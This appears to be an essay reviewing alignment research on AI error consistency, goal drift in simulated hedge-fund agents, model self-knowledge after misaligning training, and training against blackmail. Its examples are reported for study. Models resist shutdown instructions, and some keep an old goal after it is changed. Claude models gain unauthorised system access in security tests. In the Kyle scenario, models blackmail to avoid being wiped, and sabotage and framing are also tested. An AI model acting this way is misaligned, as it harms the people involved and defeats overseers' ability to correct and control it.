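Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The models' errors were less consistent on tasks that took more reasoning or more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but noticeably less consistent.

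However, when the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a result of going wrong, since a model that has made a mistake might reason for longer and reach a different answer each time.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions their remaining errors also became more consistent, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

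Averaging several answers reduces error-incoherence. If a model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08, its error-incoherence is 0.8. Averaging eight independent answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence to about 0.33. The grid AI could average eight forecasts of the storm this way, but it can't average locking the engineer out with phoning her.

Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, a capable planner with fixed aims is a poor model of how such systems fail.

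Higher error-incoherence doesn't necessarily mean that an AI's aims are less stable. In the example of the repaired program, error-incoherence always equals the share of attempts that pass, so an AI that improved from 10% to 40% would become four times as incoherent by this measure. This could explain part of the rise on hard questions, where larger models begin to succeed some of the time. It doesn't explain the difference between long and short attempts, because their accuracy was similar. Graham and colleagues also object that the measure can give counterintuitive results, and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend in the same data.

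A system can also give inconsistent answers while pursuing a consistent aim, just as a beginner at chess tries to win every game but loses each one in a different way. And a system can be consistently wrong because its developers trained it towards the wrong target. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of error could make up most of the remaining error as more capable models make fewer other mistakes. They believe their own tasks had no serious fault of this sort, so their experiments provide little evidence about how often it would happen.

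A coherent agent may give conflicting answers because a question is ambiguous or because it doesn't care about the answer. Models that got round a shutdown instruction to finish their tasks may have been resolving an ambiguity in their instructions. Graham and colleagues cite a later study in which this resistance largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority.

Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions that were hard to misread and that either had high stakes or had clearly desirable answers. They asked each question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each position, the spread is

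H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

and e^H is the effective number of positions. Twenty answers that split evenly between two positions count as 2, while a split of 19 to 1 counts as about 1.2. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged only 1.06. The test flags only glaring contradictions, so it doesn't prove that these models are coherent. But it suggests that a model can answer clear questions about right and wrong almost identically each time and still fail unpredictably at a long repair.

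### Keeping an assigned goal

An AI that answers every separate question consistently may still stray from its assigned goal during a long task, which researchers call goal drift. Arike and colleagues (2025) tested agents for this over more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. All the agents tended to drift more when a task required them to adapt over a long period under pressure to abandon the goal.

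*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each model managed a simulated hedge fund, with instructions to maximise profit. It received news and messages from stakeholders in favour of cutting emissions instead, and the simulation made the two aims incompatible. If the model has invested all its money, its drift score is the share in low-emission stocks, so a portfolio with 30% in those stocks scores 0.3.

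GPT-4o-mini drifted from its original goal over 30 steps, but the newer models hardly drifted. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

In a harder version, the instructions were to reduce the fund's emissions first and return to profit once the fund passed a threshold. After GPT-4o-mini had run a long first phase and failed to switch back properly, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the other models correctly identified profit as the goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they kept the old environmental ones.

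A model's tendency to obey the highest-ranking instruction didn't predict how well it resisted drift. When a user message directly contradicted the developer's instructions, Qwen3-235B followed the developer more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash or the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but it drifted more in several other tests.

One result resembles the goal preservation that Bostrom predicted. The researchers let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its original instructions to make reducing emissions its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. They may have been resisting the change or may not have noticed it. The version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length adopted the new goal readily, so inattention seems more likely, at least for Sonnet 4.5.

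These experiments test goals that developers assign, which may not be a model's final goals. A model that always tried to do whatever its conversation seemed to call for could follow GPT-4o-mini's bad example without changing its own aims. Drift is therefore a practical problem for engineers, but it doesn't refute the theory that a capable AI would protect its final goals.

Sticking to a goal can be dangerous too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company blames its own operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A grid AI with that fault might never drop the goal of supplying the hospital, which would make it more likely to lock the engineer out.

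### What models know about themselves

If a model could recognise such a fault in itself, it might have a reason to change. Betley and colleagues (2025), who ran the experiments in which models described their own taste for risk, also studied a model trained to write insecure code. This training made it behave badly in unrelated conversations as well. They asked the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how secure its code was and how well aligned it was with human values, and found evidence that it could report its own misalignment.

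Graham and colleagues asked a model with the same training an open-ended question about whether it differed from a standard AI assistant. One answer was fairly accurate, mentioning malware and training data with more examples of unsavoury behaviour. In another, the model described itself as a specialist in romantic stories and love letters. Most answers were vaguely sinister, without being accurate or absurd. The numerical ratings could therefore reflect a general impression of being a bad assistant and little knowledge of what the training had changed.

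A similar doubt applies to a second model, which was trained on individually harmless facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Afterwards, it often identified itself as Hitler. But it was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked, "Who am I?" So its answers about itself may show only that the training made it bring up Hitler in any context.

Narrow training made models less consistent in general. It raised the average spread of their answers by 0.10 to 0.85, and an increase of 0.85 multiplies the effective number of positions by about 2.3. The model that wrote insecure code also lost 16 points on a school mathematics test, so damage to its abilities may explain some of its inconsistency. Mixing harmless data into the training of two politically slanted models restored their consistency.

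Models may have some access to their internal states as well as to their habits. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published by Anthropic in October 2025, found evidence that language models can introspect on these states. An AI that could reliably detect such a state could warn the engineer about it.

None of these experiments shows that self-knowledge changes a model's values. Even if the model that wrote insecure code knew it was misaligned, it remained misaligned. It also had little opportunity to change, because answering a question doesn't alter a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An insight from one conversation won't carry over to the next unless someone stores it or trains the model on it.

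What a model learns in training about its intended character can affect the values it acquires. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed their "model spec", a developer's description of how a model should behave. Two models could then go through identical further training and adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents had described. But the documents described what the developers wanted the model to become. To test whether self-understanding changes values, researchers would have to give a model accurate information about a disposition it already had, without suggesting that the disposition was good or bad, and then check whether it changed.

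### Training actions and training reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how to train a serious fault out of a model. In one fictional test, a model with the goal of serving American interests learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models reasoned that they couldn't serve American interests after being wiped, so they threatened to expose him. Bostrom expects capable agents to defend themselves because of this kind of reasoning, although in this test the prompt supplied the goal.

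The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to do something similar, but its average rate of bad behaviour across the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

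The researchers got the same improvement from a dataset of 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In the smaller dataset, the AI faced no temptation itself but gave thoughtful advice to users who described ethical dilemmas. The improvement depended on the quality of that advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate was 19%.

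After this training, a model in the scenario with Kyle considered blackmail and rejected it. It reasoned that having a goal didn't justify every means of achieving it, and that the company had the right to replace it. The prompt gave it the same goal as before, but the model now gave weight to things the goal left out. This changed how it treated people, and it seems to be acting on reasons. The developers selected those reasons, and the model learned them from examples rather than by examining its old standards and finding them inadequate.

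Training that included no example conversations also worked. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

However, the model did not fully identify with the character that the documents described. It answered differently when the researchers asked what "Claude" thinks than when they asked what "you" think, and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a sabotage test when the AI in the story was not named Claude. An engineer who renamed the grid AI could therefore get somewhat different behavior from the same model.

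It is uncertain how far such training carries over to new situations. Training on close copies of the tests improved the test scores but not the results of a broader audit, while training on advice improved both. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

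*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports better results for more specific faults. AI agents developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Public benchmarks already measured all these faults, which makes them easier to train away than a flaw in a model's character that nobody has yet described.

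A model's explanations are also becoming a less complete guide to what training has changed. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If the grid AI phones the engineer and says it called because it respects her authority, she may need to look at the AI's internal activity to find out whether that is true.
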